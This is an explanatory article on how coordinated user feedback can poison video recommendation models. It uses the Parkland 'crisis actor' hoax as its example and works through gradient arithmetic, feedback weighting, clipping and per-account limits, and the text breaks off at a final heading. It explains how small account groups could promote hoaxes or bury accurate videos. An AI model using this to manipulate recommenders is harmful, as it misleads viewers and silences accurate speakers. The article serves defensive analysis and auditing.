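# How User Flags Can Poison a Video Recommendation Model

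## How user feedback can mislead a video recommender

A video recommender is a model that scores videos for a user or a search query and ranks them by score. TikTok, for example, describes its score as an estimate of how likely a person is to interact with a video, based on both that person's behaviour and other people's. Platforms train these models partly on what users do, so users can teach a model something false. Data poisoning means deliberately changing what a model learns by supplying misleading training data.

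In the Future of Life Institute podcast *The Byzantine Generals’ Problem, Poisoning, and Distributed Machine Learning* (2019), El Mahdi El Mhamdi, a computer scientist who works on learning systems with dishonest participants, gave Lucas Perry the example of someone searching for the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida. The top answer is a video calling David Hogg and other student survivors "crisis actors". Time explained the term as meaning people whom anti-gun groups pay to travel to shootings and promote gun control. The claim is false. Holan and Sherman reported in *PolitiFact’s Lie of the Year* (2018) that Hogg was in the school during the shooting and filmed on his phone while he hid in a classroom closet. People who said he came from elsewhere cited as proof a television interview he had given on holiday in California.

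### What goes wrong in the example

El Mhamdi says that the video has a wrong label and calls it a poisoned data point. He uses "label" loosely, both for the false claim in the video and for the words a person types into the search box. In machine learning, a label is the answer that a model learns to predict for an example. For a search model, that answer might be "relevant to this query" or "not relevant". A video with a false title, description or category harms the model when the training data pair it with the query "Parkland shooting" and label the pair "relevant". It has little effect on the model if it is only stored on a server.

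Honest viewers provide corrective feedback by disliking the video, or at least not approving it, and some flag it. El Mhamdi expects these reactions to make the model less likely to treat the video as a good answer to the search. He assumes that more than half of the people on the internet are not trying to poison the model, though he jokes that this is very optimistic. With an honest majority, one might expect the corrective feedback to outweigh the attackers' feedback.

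It can still lose, he argues, because the usual training method averages everybody's influence, and an average responds to the size of each contribution as well as to the number of contributors. His figure is 20 accounts on a platform with two billion. A dozen people in a house could create those accounts by hand and build them up over time, with no bot army and no break-in. Their strength comes from what he calls amplitude. A bare like produces a small update to the model. An account that likes the video, comments early, draws replies and then posts a follow-up video, having already made itself a reference on gun control, would produce a much larger one. (His remedy is to replace the average with a rule closer to a median.)

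Perry objected that plenty of other prominent accounts would surely see the same video and push back. El Mhamdi replied by describing how an account gains amplitude, which doesn't really answer the objection. He gives a better answer later in the interview, when he discusses vaccines. Opponents of vaccination make videos about it, while people who consider vaccines safe mostly don't. On a topic like that, nearly all the prominent accounts may be on one side, and El Mhamdi concedes that some topics may lack an honest majority.

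### One training step in numbers

Training pushes a model by adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it, to lower the loss, which measures how far the model's predictions are from the labels. The gradient lists the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter, meaning whether the loss rises or falls when that parameter increases slightly, and how steeply. Each training step moves the parameters a short way in the direction opposite the gradient to reduce the loss.

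Suppose the model has a single parameter, its relevance score for the crisis-actor video on the query "Parkland shooting", and that score is 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. A viewer dislikes the video, and the platform records the label 0, "not relevant". If the loss is the square of the difference between the score and the label, it is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The slope of the loss is 2 × 0.7 = 1.4, which is positive, so the score must fall to reduce the loss. How far the score drops depends on a step size that the engineers choose. With a step size of 0.1, it drops by 0.14 to 0.56, and the loss falls to about 0.31.

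An approving viewer would have supplied the label 1. The gap would then be only 0.3, the slope would be −0.6, and the score would rise to 0.76. On equal terms, the dislike changes the score more than twice as much as the approval, because the prediction was further from the dislike's label. A few approving accounts can outweigh many dislikes only if the terms are unequal, which is why El Mhamdi's example depends so much on amplitude.

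A real model has millions of parameters or more, and many videos and queries share them. When the platform updates the model based on one clip, it therefore also changes the scores for similar clips and searches.

The loss measures only disagreement with the recorded labels, not whether those labels are true. If false labels carry most of the weight, the model appears to improve as it learns to match them. El Mhamdi has to state separately that he is imagining a world in which people care about accurate search results.

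The survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes data poisoning from model poisoning. In data poisoning, the attacker adds false interactions to the training set, and the platform trains on real and false data together. The survey treats this as one optimisation inside another, in which the platform picks the parameters that minimise its loss and the attacker picks false data that makes those parameters serve the attacker's goal. In model poisoning, the attacker tampers with the gradients themselves, for instance where users' devices do part of the training and upload the results.

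El Mhamdi and his colleagues proved that a single Byzantine participant, meaning one that can send any gradient it likes, can poison a system that averages gradients. But a viewer can only click, comment and upload, and the platform decides how to turn those actions into labels and weights. The proof therefore does not carry over directly to viewers, and how far it applies depends on how much weight the platform lets one account accumulate.

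### What a flag, a dislike, a "not interested" click and a skip express

El Mhamdi treats dislikes and flags as one correction. Both are negative feedback, meaning any signal of disapproval, but they express different things and may go to different places.

A flag is a report that a video breaks the platform's rules, whereas a dislike is an opinion of the video. YouTube reviews flagged videos rather than removing them automatically, and says that if its reviewers find no violation, "no amount of reporting will change that". YouTube's account of how recommendations work lists dislikes among the primary signals, along with "Not interested" and "Don't recommend channel" clicks. The list doesn't include flags, though they could still be a minor signal. A viewer who flags the crisis-actor video and does nothing else may therefore trigger a review without changing what the recommender learns, and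 in that case part of the correction El Mhamdi counts on never reaches the average.

A "not interested" click is more about the recommendation than the video. According to YouTube's *Manage your recommendations & search results*, a user who clicks it can then give a reason, such as "I've already watched the video", so the click can come from someone who thought the video was excellent. A platform that treats every such click as a sign of a bad video will get some labels wrong even without an attacker.

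Users skip a video by scrolling past it, and the platform infers a lack of interest. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran automated accounts on TikTok that skipped videos after 0.2 to 2 seconds, roughly as a person would. Hardly anyone can judge a factual claim in that time, so a skip is very weak evidence that a video is false, though skips presumably far outnumber flags.

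Kaplan and colleagues found that skipping videos on a topic and marking them "Not Interested" both reduced that topic in the account's own feed, and that the button was usually more effective. Clearing conspiracy videos off one's own home page in this way is personalisation, and it neither poisons nor corrects other people's recommendations. Poisoning in El Mhamdi's sense requires one user's feedback to affect what other users are recommended, and on YouTube at least some feedback does. YouTube tells video makers that it looks at whether people chose to watch a video, ignored it or clicked "not interested" to help predict whether a user will watch and enjoy it.

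### Promotion and suppression

In the Parkland example, the attackers try to raise a false video, which is called promotion. Attackers can also use feedback to try to lower an accurate video, which is called suppression. Suppose a survivor posts an accurate account of the shooting, and a coordinated group, meaning accounts that give feedback according to a shared plan, responds with false flags and many dislikes. If the platform turns those reactions into labels, the model learns that the accurate video is a poor answer to the search. Wang and colleagues make much the same division between targeted attacks that promote particular items and those that demote them, and they distinguish both from attacks that aim to make every recommendation worse.

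The system's designers have to consider both aims, because a defence against one can advance the other. Giving negative feedback more weight helps honest viewers bury the crisis-actor video, but it also helps a coordinated group bury the survivor's video. The model receives only the clicks, so it has no direct way to distinguish the two situations.

Groups do coordinate false flags. *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report* (Gleicher, 2021) described a network in Vietnam that filed hundreds and sometimes thousands of complaints against activists and other critics of the government to try to get them removed from Facebook. The network relied mainly on authentic and duplicate accounts, so a defence that looks only for bots would have missed much of it. Meta now calls this mass reporting, which it defines as a coordinated effort to abuse its reporting systems to get accounts or content incorrectly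 removed. The Columbia Journalism Review described pro-government forces doing the same to footage from the Syrian war, on YouTube as well as Facebook.

A small number of reports can have a large effect. The Business Standard's *YouTube takes down Xinjiang videos, forces rights group to seek alternative*, a Reuters story, describes a channel with nearly 11,000 videos, many of them testimony from people who say that relatives disappeared in China's Xinjiang region. YouTube blocked the whole channel after reports against twelve of its videos. It reinstated some of the twelve on appeal, so it later judged some of the blocks to be mistakes, but this does not show who filed the reports or whether they acted together.

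All these disputes were over removal, where a moderator or an automated rule decides whether content stays up. Suppression through the recommender would be harder to notice, because the video would stay online but appear lower in the results, and its maker would receive no notice to appeal against. The removal cases are good evidence that people will organise to file false reports, but they don't show whether such reports lower a video's rank.

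### How much weight the example can bear

El Mhamdi based his thought experiment on a real event. In February 2018, a video claiming that Hogg was a crisis actor reached the top of YouTube's trending list. The mechanism El Mhamdi proposes, which involves hyperactive accounts, is his own conjecture. YouTube instead told reporters that its system had misclassified the video because it contained footage from an authoritative news source.

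When Perry asked in the Future of Life Institute interview how a platform weights one account's behaviour against another's, El Mhamdi answered "we don't know" and said he was talking about a general setting in which a platform combines gradients from behaviour. Towards the end, he called what he had been describing "speculative thought experiments" and added that people inside the big platforms could probably check it. He also mentioned student experiments on public recommender datasets in which a tiny fraction of participants could steer a film recommender, but he didn't say how tiny.

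One of El Mhamdi's premises is weaker now than it was in 2019, when he could say that mainstream platforms were good at stopping anyone from creating fake accounts in bulk, so malicious accounts would always be a negligible share of the total. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts that one operation mass-produced in Pakistan, probably to hold until they were old enough to pass as established users. Meta files the case under fraud and doesn't connect it to flags or rankings. Those accounts are still only about 0.03 per cent of El Mhamdi's two billion, but far fewer people react to one video under one search. If only a few thousand do, a small part of that stock would outnumber them, and even his 20 hand-made accounts would be a visible share of the feedback before anyone gave them extra weight.

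## Find out what each feedback button changes

How much 20 accounts could shift a recommender depends on where the platform sends their feedback. Anyone who builds, defends or audits a recommender should therefore start by listing every signal a viewer can give, from a flag to a quick skip, and finding out everything each one changes, because one click can have several effects.

### Five routes a signal can take

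| Route | What the feedback changes | Whose recommendations can change |
|---|---|---|
| Review | Whether the video stays up under the platform's rules | Everyone's, if the platform removes or restricts the video |
| Personal filter | Which videos or channels the platform hides from the person who clicked | Normally only that person's |
| Ranking label | The model that ranks videos, through training | Everyone's |
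| Classifier label | A separate model, whose score the ranking system then uses | Everyone's |
| Threshold calibration | The cut-off at which the platform drops a video as too risky to recommend | Everyone's |

If a flag just triggers a review, it hurts an accurate video only when a reviewer or an automated rule makes the wrong decision. But if the platform also trains a model on its reviewers' decisions, a mistake about one video can lower the ranking of similar videos.

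Users who click "not interested" often expect a personal filter that reduces similar content without penalising the video or its maker, as De Toni, Consonni and colleagues (2026) point out in *With a Little Help From My Friends*. X, formerly Twitter, has such a filter. According to *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, an independent analysis of its code, one "not interested" click multiplies the score of everything by the post's author by 0.2 in the clicker's own feed, and the multiplier rises steadily back to 1 over 140 days.

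*You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (De Toni, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) found that about 8 per cent of the users it analysed on Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, were shown a video again after rejecting it. What a filter hides from one user can also depend on other people's clicks. *CONREC* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a model for Alibaba's shopping site Taobao that generates items a user would probably dislike. The system then hides any product whose embedding, the list of numbers that represents it, is too close to that of a generated item. Each shopper has a separate filter, but the model learns from many shoppers' dislikes, including which products the same people tend to reject, so false clicks in that data could change what it hides from everyone else.

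The dislike in the Parkland worked example was a ranking label. *Benefiting from Negative yet Informative Feedback by Contrasting Opposing Sequential Patterns* (Ivanova, Frolov and Vasilev, 2025) briefly mentions that some researchers use a loss that rewards a model for not recommending items with negative feedback.

Feedback is easier to miss when it is used as a classifier label. In some of the systems that De Toni and colleagues tested in 2025, a classifier trained on positive and negative feedback scored each video for each user. The system dropped videos with poor scores, and a second model ranked the rest by predicted watch time. An auditor who inspected only the second model's training data would find no negative clicks and might conclude that those clicks had no effect.

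The same systems also calibrated a threshold, λ. The operator chooses α, the largest average share of unwanted videos to tolerate. For each possible λ, the system computes R(λ), the share of recommendations that each user in a held-out group of n rejected, averaged over the group. It then picks the most lenient threshold for which (n × R(λ) + 1) / (n + 1) is no greater than α. The added 1 is a safety margin that counts one extra user who rejected everything.

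The system applies the same cut-off to everyone. If the held-out users reject 8 per cent of their recommendations and the target is 5 per cent, the system tightens the cut-off, and even people who have never pressed a feedback button lose borderline videos. The 2025 results suggest that users who reject many videos make the cut-off stricter for everyone. De Toni and colleagues later tested whether a coordinated group could exploit this. They describe that work as an audit before deployment, so it warns about a proposed design and isn't evidence that any platform calibrates its feed this way.

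### What the platforms disclose

Based on YouTube's public statements, dislikes and "not interested" clicks seem to serve as labels for either a ranking model or a classifier, but it's unclear which. YouTube may also use them to filter that user's own recommendations. TikTok's description of its score is just as unclear about how a "not interested" click is used.

*Learning and Optimization of Implicit Negative Feedback for Industrial Short-video Recommender System* (Pan, Chang and colleagues, 2023), written partly by Kuaishou engineers, describes a ranking model deployed there. For each viewer and video, the model predicts two kinds of long viewing, both defined by comparison with other people who watched the same video, and a view of under three seconds, which counts as negative feedback. The system ranks videos by a weighted sum of these three predictions. The weight on a predicted short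 view is negative, and the engineers set its size according to what the platform needs.

Kuaishou's model uses a quick skip as one of its three ranking labels. The explicit "reduce similar videos" button isn't one of them, but the engineers used it to evaluate the model. In a seven-day trial on 5 per cent of users, people pressed the button 0.251 per cent fewer times than under a version without the component that processes mixed feedback. That is a small improvement, and it doesn't show what the button does elsewhere in Kuaishou's system.

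### X's weight on a predicted report

X's published code is a rare public example of a numerical weight for a report, X's word for a flag, though X isn't mainly a video platform. The 2023 formula has the same form as Kuaishou's. For each post and viewer, a model predicts the chance of a like, a reply, a report and so on, and the system multiplies each prediction by its weight and adds up the results. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists a weight of −369 for a report and −74 for other negative feedback. *Engagement Weight Calculator*, a tool built on an independent reading of the code, lists a weight of 0.5 for a like.

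With those weights, a 0.1 per cent predicted chance of a report lowers a post's score by 0.369, and offsetting that would take a 74 per cent predicted chance of a like. A 2 per cent predicted chance of other negative feedback lowers the score by 1.48, nearly three times what a certain like would add.

The 369-point weight multiplies the model's predicted probability that one particular viewer will report the post, not the number of reports already filed. Past reports matter earlier, when the model learns from them what people tend to report. A hundred false reports would lower an accurate post's score for honest viewers only if the model came to predict that those viewers would report it too. The model might instead learn that those hundred accounts report a lot of things.

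But even a small rise in the prediction, from 0.1 to 0.3 per cent, would lower the post's score by another 0.738 points, more than a like predicted with certainty could add. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* welcomed the heavy weight on negative feedback because it lets people improve their own feeds by spending a little time teaching the algorithm what they don't want. The same weight applies, however, when someone clicks in bad faith.

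Any such number should come with a date. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, valued a reply at 27 retweets and a like at half a retweet, whereas the calculator's weights make a reply worth 13.5 retweets. Twitter may have revised the weights between the two sets of figures, since Landian News was reporting on an update.

The code has changed a good deal since then. X's notes, which include an update of 15 May 2026, describe a system that ranks posts with a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots (X, 2026). Predicted reports, blocks, mutes and "not interested" clicks all carry negative weights in the 2026 code, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. A blog analysis, *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, counts about sixty predictions and reports that the weights are now published with the code, with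 a like again at 0.5. These sources don't show that the weight for a report is still −369, but anyone who needs the figure can look it up in the current release.

### Pressing the buttons from outside

Someone without access to the code can test the buttons by pressing them and recording what happens. Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, did this in August 2022 with 140 automated accounts, one of which failed. Each account watched 40 videos, for up to 30 minutes each, on one of four topics: the alt-right, opposition to religion, the American political left or the American political right. It then repeated a single action 40 times to try to remove the topic from its recommendations. The researchers recorded the top ten recommendations on the homepage and the top ten beside a video before each account watched its videos, after it watched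 them, and after it repeated the action.

Watching worked quickly. Depending on the topic, its share of the homepage rose from between 2 and 11 per cent to between 20 and 37 per cent. The clean-up actions differed widely:

| Repeated action | Average change in the topic's share of the homepage |
|---|---|
| Click "Not interested" on a recommended video | −88% |
| Delete watched videos from the history | −77% |
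| Click "Don't recommend channel" | −49% |
| Dislike videos already watched | −45% |
| Watch politically neutral news | −38% |
| Open recommended videos and dislike them | −30% |
| Only refresh the page | +32% |

The order of the middle rows is not very reliable. Each combination of topic and action had five accounts with ten recommendations each, so one video shifts the topic's share by two percentage points. Only "Not interested" and "Don't recommend channel" produced statistically significant reductions in all four topics. No action significantly changed the recommendations beside a video, so a button that works on one page may do little on another.

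"Don't recommend channel" behaves like a filter on a named channel, while "Not interested" seems to reduce recommendations of any videos that the system considers similar, including ones from channels the account never clicked on. After "Don't recommend channel", almost nothing remained on the homepage from the channels the account had rejected, but other channels on the same topic still filled 16 to 24 per cent of it. After "Not interested", other channels on the topic filled only 0 to 10 per cent.

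Liu and colleagues describe a 2022 Mozilla study, by Ricks and McCrosky, that tested the same controls with real users. Volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to each recommendation. In the background, the extension randomly assigned users to different native YouTube buttons. Later recommendations were least similar to the rejected videos for users assigned to "Don't recommend channel". Perhaps the closest matches to a rejected video often come from the same channel. If so, blocking the channel would do well on Mozilla's measure and less well on a measure of the whole topic. Mozilla's volunteers also kept using YouTube normally and may have watched the kind of video they had just rejected, which the automated accounts could not do.

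Both YouTube tests are four years old, and Liu and colleagues warned that the site's controls change often. The TikTok audit by Kaplan and colleagues is more recent, from 2026.

These audits don't show whether one account's clicks affect other accounts, because they compared each account's clicks only with its own later recommendations. An 88 per cent reduction could come from a purely personal filter or from a ranking label that shifts everyone's results slightly. To tell which, a tester would need a second set of accounts that never click anything, and would check whether their recommendations change when the first set starts clicking. On a live platform, the effect of a few dozen accounts could easily be too small to see, and a tester who made it large enough to see would be poisoning the system. The platform's own engineers can run the comparison on a copy of the system.

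### Rare clicks and plentiful skips

Few people use these buttons, partly because many don't know about them. Liu and colleagues also surveyed adult YouTube users in the US and, after adjusting for age and gender, estimated that 44 per cent were unaware of "Not interested". Only 35 per cent knew about "Don't recommend channel". Nearly everyone knew about the dislike button, but of those who knew about it and had received unwanted recommendations, only 38 per cent had used it to get rid of them.

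The best public numbers on how often people use these buttons come from Kuaishou. *KuaiRand* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022) provides a month of records from 27,285 users, covering about 322 million ordinary recommendations and 12 kinds of feedback. De Toni and colleagues (2025) found that about 29 per cent of these users had rejected at least one video, using either "Do not recommend" or "Report". Of those, 60 per cent rejected fewer than one in every thousand videos they saw, and 96 per cent fewer than one in a hundred. A user in the 60 per cent who saw the median 4,623 videos would have rejected at most four that month. The analysis gives no separate rate for reports, which may well be rarer still.

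The 2026 paper by De Toni and colleagues gives a much lower average, about 0.002 per cent per user, and cites the 2025 paper for it, but the 2025 breakdown doesn't support that figure. Even if every user in the breakdown were at the bottom of their bracket, the average among those who rejected anything would be about 0.097 per cent. Counting the other 71 per cent of users as zeros still leaves about 0.028 per cent, some 14 times the quoted figure. The most likely explanation is that a fraction was written as a percentage, since 0.002 as a fraction is 0.2 per cent, which would fit the breakdown. Elsewhere in the paper, De Toni and colleagues call a rate of 0.1 per cent close to what happens in practice, and that is the safer figure to plan with.

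At that rate, an ordinary video with 10,000 viewers draws about ten rejections. El Mhamdi's 20 accounts could supply 20, twice as many as all the honest viewers together, even without the amplitude he gives them. Because so few viewers press the explicit buttons, those buttons are attractive to a coordinated group wherever the platform uses them as labels.

The scarcity of negative clicks also makes them hard to learn from. In the 2025 experiments, two models that used negative clicks had to replace more videos than two that ignored them to cut unwanted content by the same amount. The researchers suspect there were too few clicks. On Taobao, Chen and colleagues found that a model became 45 per cent worse at predicting what users would reject when it was given their positive histories as well as their negative ones, apparently because the longer positive histories drew most of its attention.

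Platforms therefore have a strong reason to learn from skips. *Understanding and Modeling Passive-Negative Feedback for Short-video Sequential Recommendation* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) found that in another Kuaishou dataset, skips were nearly as common as proper viewings, while explicit rejections were far rarer than either. X may also have moved toward learning from passive behavior. In 2023 the Knight First Amendment Institute noted that Twitter apparently didn't predict whether a user would pause on a post, but the 2026 list of predictions in PPC Land includes the time a user spends on a post.

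A system that treats skips as dislikes will get many labels wrong. When Pan and colleagues trained a standard model with skipped videos among its negative examples, its recommendations were worse than when those examples were all chosen at random. Most of the skipped videos came from the same categories as videos the person had watched properly at around the same time, so the viewer may just have seen enough of the subject for one day.

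Long viewing misleads in the opposite direction, because it can look like approval. In the 2025 Kuaishou analysis, watch times were distributed in much the same way for videos that people rejected and videos that they didn't. People who rejected a video only when it was shown again had watched it for half a second on average the first time and nearly 11 seconds the second, about the full length of a typical clip there. Kuaishou's three-second rule would usually record the first showing as negative, while the second could easily count as engaged viewing. Similarly, someone who watches the whole crisis-actor video in disbelief and then flags it could give the ranking model a positive signal about the video, while the flag goes to a reviewer.

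## Calculate how feedback moves the model

If a platform does use flags as ranking labels, recording 0 for a flag and 1 for an approval, we can calculate how far one click moves the score and how much extra influence El Mhamdi's 20 accounts would need.

### The gradient of one piece of feedback

The earlier worked example treated the relevance score itself as the model's only parameter and kept it between 0 and 1. Models more often compute a score s that can be any number, and turn it into a probability p with the sigmoid function, p = 1 / (1 + e^−s). A score of 0 gives p = 0.5, a score of 2 gives 0.88 and a score of −2 gives 0.12. The usual loss for a yes-or-no label y is the log loss:

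L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

For an approval, y = 1 and the loss is −log p, which is small when p is close to 1. For a flag, y = 0 and the loss is −log(1 − p), which is small when p is close to 0.

The slope of the loss with respect to s is its slope with respect to p multiplied by the slope of p with respect to s. The slope of the loss with respect to p is −y/p + (1 − y)/(1 − p), and the slope of p with respect to s is p(1 − p). Multiplying them gives −y(1 − p) + (1 − y)p, which simplifies to p − y.

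The slope is therefore p for a flag and p − 1 for an approval. Training moves the score in the direction opposite to the slope, so a flag lowers the score in proportion to p and an approval raises it in proportion to 1 − p. At p = 0.5, a flag and an approval move the score equally far. At p = 0.9, one flag moves it nine times as far as one approval.

If engineers used the squared loss with the same sigmoid, the slope for a flag would be 2p²(1 − p). At p = 0.99 that is about 0.02, compared with 0.99 under the log loss, so flags would hardly move a model that gave a hoax a very high probability of being relevant.

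Under log loss, the slope of a single unweighted event's loss with respect to s is at most 1 in absolute value, however strongly the user feels.

### A thousand flags against 20 accounts

The numbers in this example are invented. A thousand honest users each flag a hoax once. Twenty coordinated accounts each produce 100 events that the platform records as approvals, such as repeat views, comments and shares. The model starts at p = 0.5.

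If the platform averages over events, it combines 1,000 slopes of +0.5 with 2,000 slopes of −0.5, for a mean of (500 − 1,000) / 3,000 = −0.167. Because the mean is negative, training raises the hoax's score, even though honest users outnumber the group by fifty to one. The score keeps rising until p equals the average label, where the mean slope is zero. With 2,000 approvals among 3,000 events, that happens at p = 0.667.

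If the platform first averages each account's events and then averages over accounts, 1,000 accounts each contribute a slope of +0.5 and 20 each contribute −0.5. The mean slope is 490 / 1,020 = +0.480, so the score falls, and p settles at 20 / 1,020 = 0.020.

Users behave the same way in both calculations. The group breaks even under event averaging when each of its 20 accounts has 50 events (20 × 50 = 1,000), but extra events give it no advantage under account averaging.

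At the planning rate of 0.1 per cent, however, it takes a million viewers to produce a thousand honest flags. A video with 10,000 viewers can expect only ten, and then even account averaging gives 20 / 30, or 0.667 again. Counting each account once protects an honest majority among the people who give feedback, but a little-watched video may not have one.

The score in a production model may never settle at the values of p above. *Improving Training Stability for Multitask Ranking Models in Recommender Systems* (Tang, Sathiamoorthy and colleagues, 2023) describes a YouTube ranking model that trains on data from old to new and never converges, because new data keep arriving. The values of p are better read as targets that the score moves towards while the mix of feedback stays the same.

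### Where 500 times the influence could come from

In the Future of Life Institute interview, Perry asked why 20 bad gradients should matter against 10,000 good ones. El Mhamdi answered "the amplitude". He compared the 20 accounts to a billionaire who walks into a room of poorly paid academics and makes the average person there a millionaire.

For the slopes to balance at p = 0.5, each of the 20 accounts needs 10,000 / 20 = 500 times an ordinary user's influence. For other values of p, the multiple is 500 × p / (1 − p). Holding the hoax at 0.9 therefore takes 4,500 times the ordinary influence, while holding it at 0.1 takes only about 56 times. Because a search page ranks videos against one another, a hoax at 0.1 still ranks first if every other video on the page is lower.

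The billionaire comparison doesn't fit a single click, because the slope of one unweighted event has an upper limit and a salary doesn't. The factor of 500 must come from elsewhere in the system.

More events are the obvious candidate, and online activity is very uneven. University of Bath's *The (not so) funhouse mirror factory* (2026) reports that 10 per cent of users produce more than 90 per cent of political content online, so the average user in that tenth produces at least 81 times as much as the average user outside it. This ratio is for posts rather than feedback on one video, and it is well below 500, though the most active accounts in that tenth must be far above its average. An account can like a video only once, so 500 approving events from one account would have to come from actions it can repeat.

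Giving an event a weight of 500 in the loss has the same effect as training on 500 copies of it. The blog post *Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression* shows this by treating weighting as a change in the distribution of the training data. YouTube used large weights in the system described in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016), where one network picked a few hundred candidate videos and another ranked them. In the ranking network, a showing that the user clicked had a weight equal to the time the user then spent watching, and a showing that the user ignored had a weight of 1.

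If the unit was seconds, 20 accounts that each watched a hoax for 500 seconds would have matched 10,000 people who ignored it. This would help the attackers little, even though it appears to supply the missing factor, because the same weights apply to every video. Heavy weights help a coordinated group only when its actions can get them more easily than other people's can. The ranking network learns roughly the expected seconds of viewing per showing, which is about 1 for this hoax. If 5 per cent of 10,000 people click an ordinary video and watch it for 200 seconds, its weighted clicks add up to 100,000 against 9,500 ignored showings. That ratio of about 10.5 ranks it far above the hoax.

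The length of a user's embedding can also affect how much influence their feedback has. In many recommenders, the score is the dot product of a user's embedding and a video's embedding, so the gradient for the video's embedding is p − y multiplied by the user's embedding. If one user's embedding is twice as long as another's, the same click moves the video's embedding twice as far. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2022) argue in *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Recommendation with Unbalanced Interactions* that very active users end up with longer embeddings because they accumulate more updates. The paper's remedy is to rescale every user's embedding to length 1 during training. Active users still contribute more events after this change. In the paper's film-rating data, an average film had interactions from about 137 active users and 34 inactive ones.

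El Mhamdi says that early comments are amplified, and the training algorithm may also favor early feedback. The YouTube model described by Tang and colleagues uses Adagrad, which divides each parameter's gradient by the square root of the sum of its past squared gradients. A parameter that has received little feedback therefore changes a lot at first. With a typical starting sum of 0.1 and a gradient that stays at 0.5, the first update is about 8.5 times as large as the hundredth. If a parameter is tied to one new video, the first accounts to react would affect it more than later ones. YouTube's training reduces this effect by drawing batches at random from a moving window of recent data rather than processing events one by one.

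Of the sources of amplitude, El Mhamdi stresses engagement from other people most. A provocative comment draws replies, and if the platform records a reply as approval of the video, honest users who argue with the comment help to promote the hoax. In the invented example, suppose half of the 1,000 honest users flag the video and post one angry reply that the platform labels 1. Under account averaging, each of those 500 people has an average label of 0.5, and p settles at (250 + 20) / 1,020 = 0.265, up from 0.020. A cap on individual accounts would not affect these replies, because they come from 500 separate, genuine accounts. The platform would have to stop recording replies that argue with a comment as approval of the video.

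### What clipping and account limits do

Clipping shortens any gradient longer than a maximum length λ to that length, without changing its direction. Tang and colleagues describe clipping in a YouTube ranking model, where it prevents steps so large that the model breaks down, and they propose a stricter version because the usual one wasn't enough. This clipping acts on the combined gradient of a whole batch. In the invented example, clipping the average gradient from −0.167 to −0.1 would slow the hoax's rise but not stop it. Clipping each event separately at 1 would change nothing, because no unweighted event has a gradient longer than 1.

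Clipping protects the score if it applies to each account's total. The 100 approvals from one coordinated account add up to −50 at p = 0.5, and a limit of 1 cuts that to −1. The average over accounts becomes (500 − 20) / 1,020 = +0.471, and the hoax falls to p = 0.020, as it does when each account counts once. An auditor who hears that a platform "clips gradients" should ask what it adds together before it clips. (A median, or El Mhamdi's own rule, Krum, replaces the average altogether.)

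YouTube's 2016 candidate network came close to averaging by account. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* reports that generating a fixed number of training examples per user weighted users equally in the loss and improved live results. The paper describes a ranking network that instead weighted clicks by watch time, so activity may have counted differently in the two stages.

A fixed quota per user also lets an account concentrate its influence on one video. Suppose each account supplies 50 training examples a month. A viewer who watched 500 different videos supplies, on average, a tenth of an example about each. Unless the platform removes repeats, an account that played only the hoax could supply 50 examples about it and have 500 times the ordinary viewer's influence on that video. To prevent this, the platform needs to limit each account's examples per video as well as in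 total.

Other published rules fall between weighting every event equally and weighting every account equally. *A Simple yet Effective Negative Sampling Plugin for Constructing Positive Sample Pairs* (2026) gives each user the weight 1 / log(a × n + 1), where n is the number of items the user has interacted with and a controls how strongly activity affects the weight. If n were the number of events instead and a were 1, an account with 100 events would have about 15 times the total influence of an account with one event, compared with 100 times if every event had equal weight.

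*InitGen* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a bounded weight already used by the assistant on OPPO phones, which suggests questions for users to tap. The system sorts users into groups by activity. Groups that click more often than average get a weight between 0.5 and 1, and groups that click less often get one between 1 and 1.5. The system multiplies this weight by a second one, based on how highly its ranking model scored the suggestions, and takes the square root of the product. If the second weight is 1 for everybody, one group's feedback can count at most about 1.7 times as much as another's.

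| How the platform counts feedback | Where p settles in the invented example |
|---|---|
| Every event equally | 0.667 |
| *InitGen*'s weights, at their most favourable to the honest users | 0.536 |
| Logarithmic weight, counting events | 0.231 |
| Every account equally | 0.020 |

Shi and colleagues report that their whole system raised the click rate from 0.95 per cent in the previous version to 1.61 per cent. Other changes contributed to that gain, so it can't be credited to the activity weight alone. They designed the weight to balance ordinary users, and it would do little against accounts that act 100 times as often.

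Some weighting rules would increase a small group's influence. *Cura* (2023) trains a model on Reddit votes and divides the weight of each upvote by the number of upvotes that user has cast, and likewise for downvotes. A new account's only upvote therefore counts 1,000 times as much as an upvote from someone who has cast 1,000, which would help an attacker if new accounts are easy to fake. *Cura* also gives more weight to whichever opinion is rarer on a post, and multiplies the weight of downvotes by 1.5. If 1,000 people cast their only downvote on a hoax and 20 accounts cast their only upvote, the downvotes have a total weight of 1,530 and the upvotes 1,020. A shared relevance score trained with those weights would settle at 0.4, however badly the upvoters were outnumbered. This weighting suits *Cura* because its model predicts how each user would vote and so has to learn minority opinions,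 but it would be a bad rule for a search engine.

Limits on active accounts may also reduce accuracy. In *Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations*, Liu, Weis and colleagues (2025) added different groups of users to a model's training data and measured how well it then recommended to a fixed set of other users. Adding active users with unusual tastes improved overall accuracy the most in all three datasets. This may be partly because active users each contribute more data, since the comparison held constant the number of users added but not the number of interactions. Even so, the users whose data improve a recommender most can look a lot like El Mhamdi's hyperactive accounts when judged by activity alone.

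### Google's "not-to-recommend" loss

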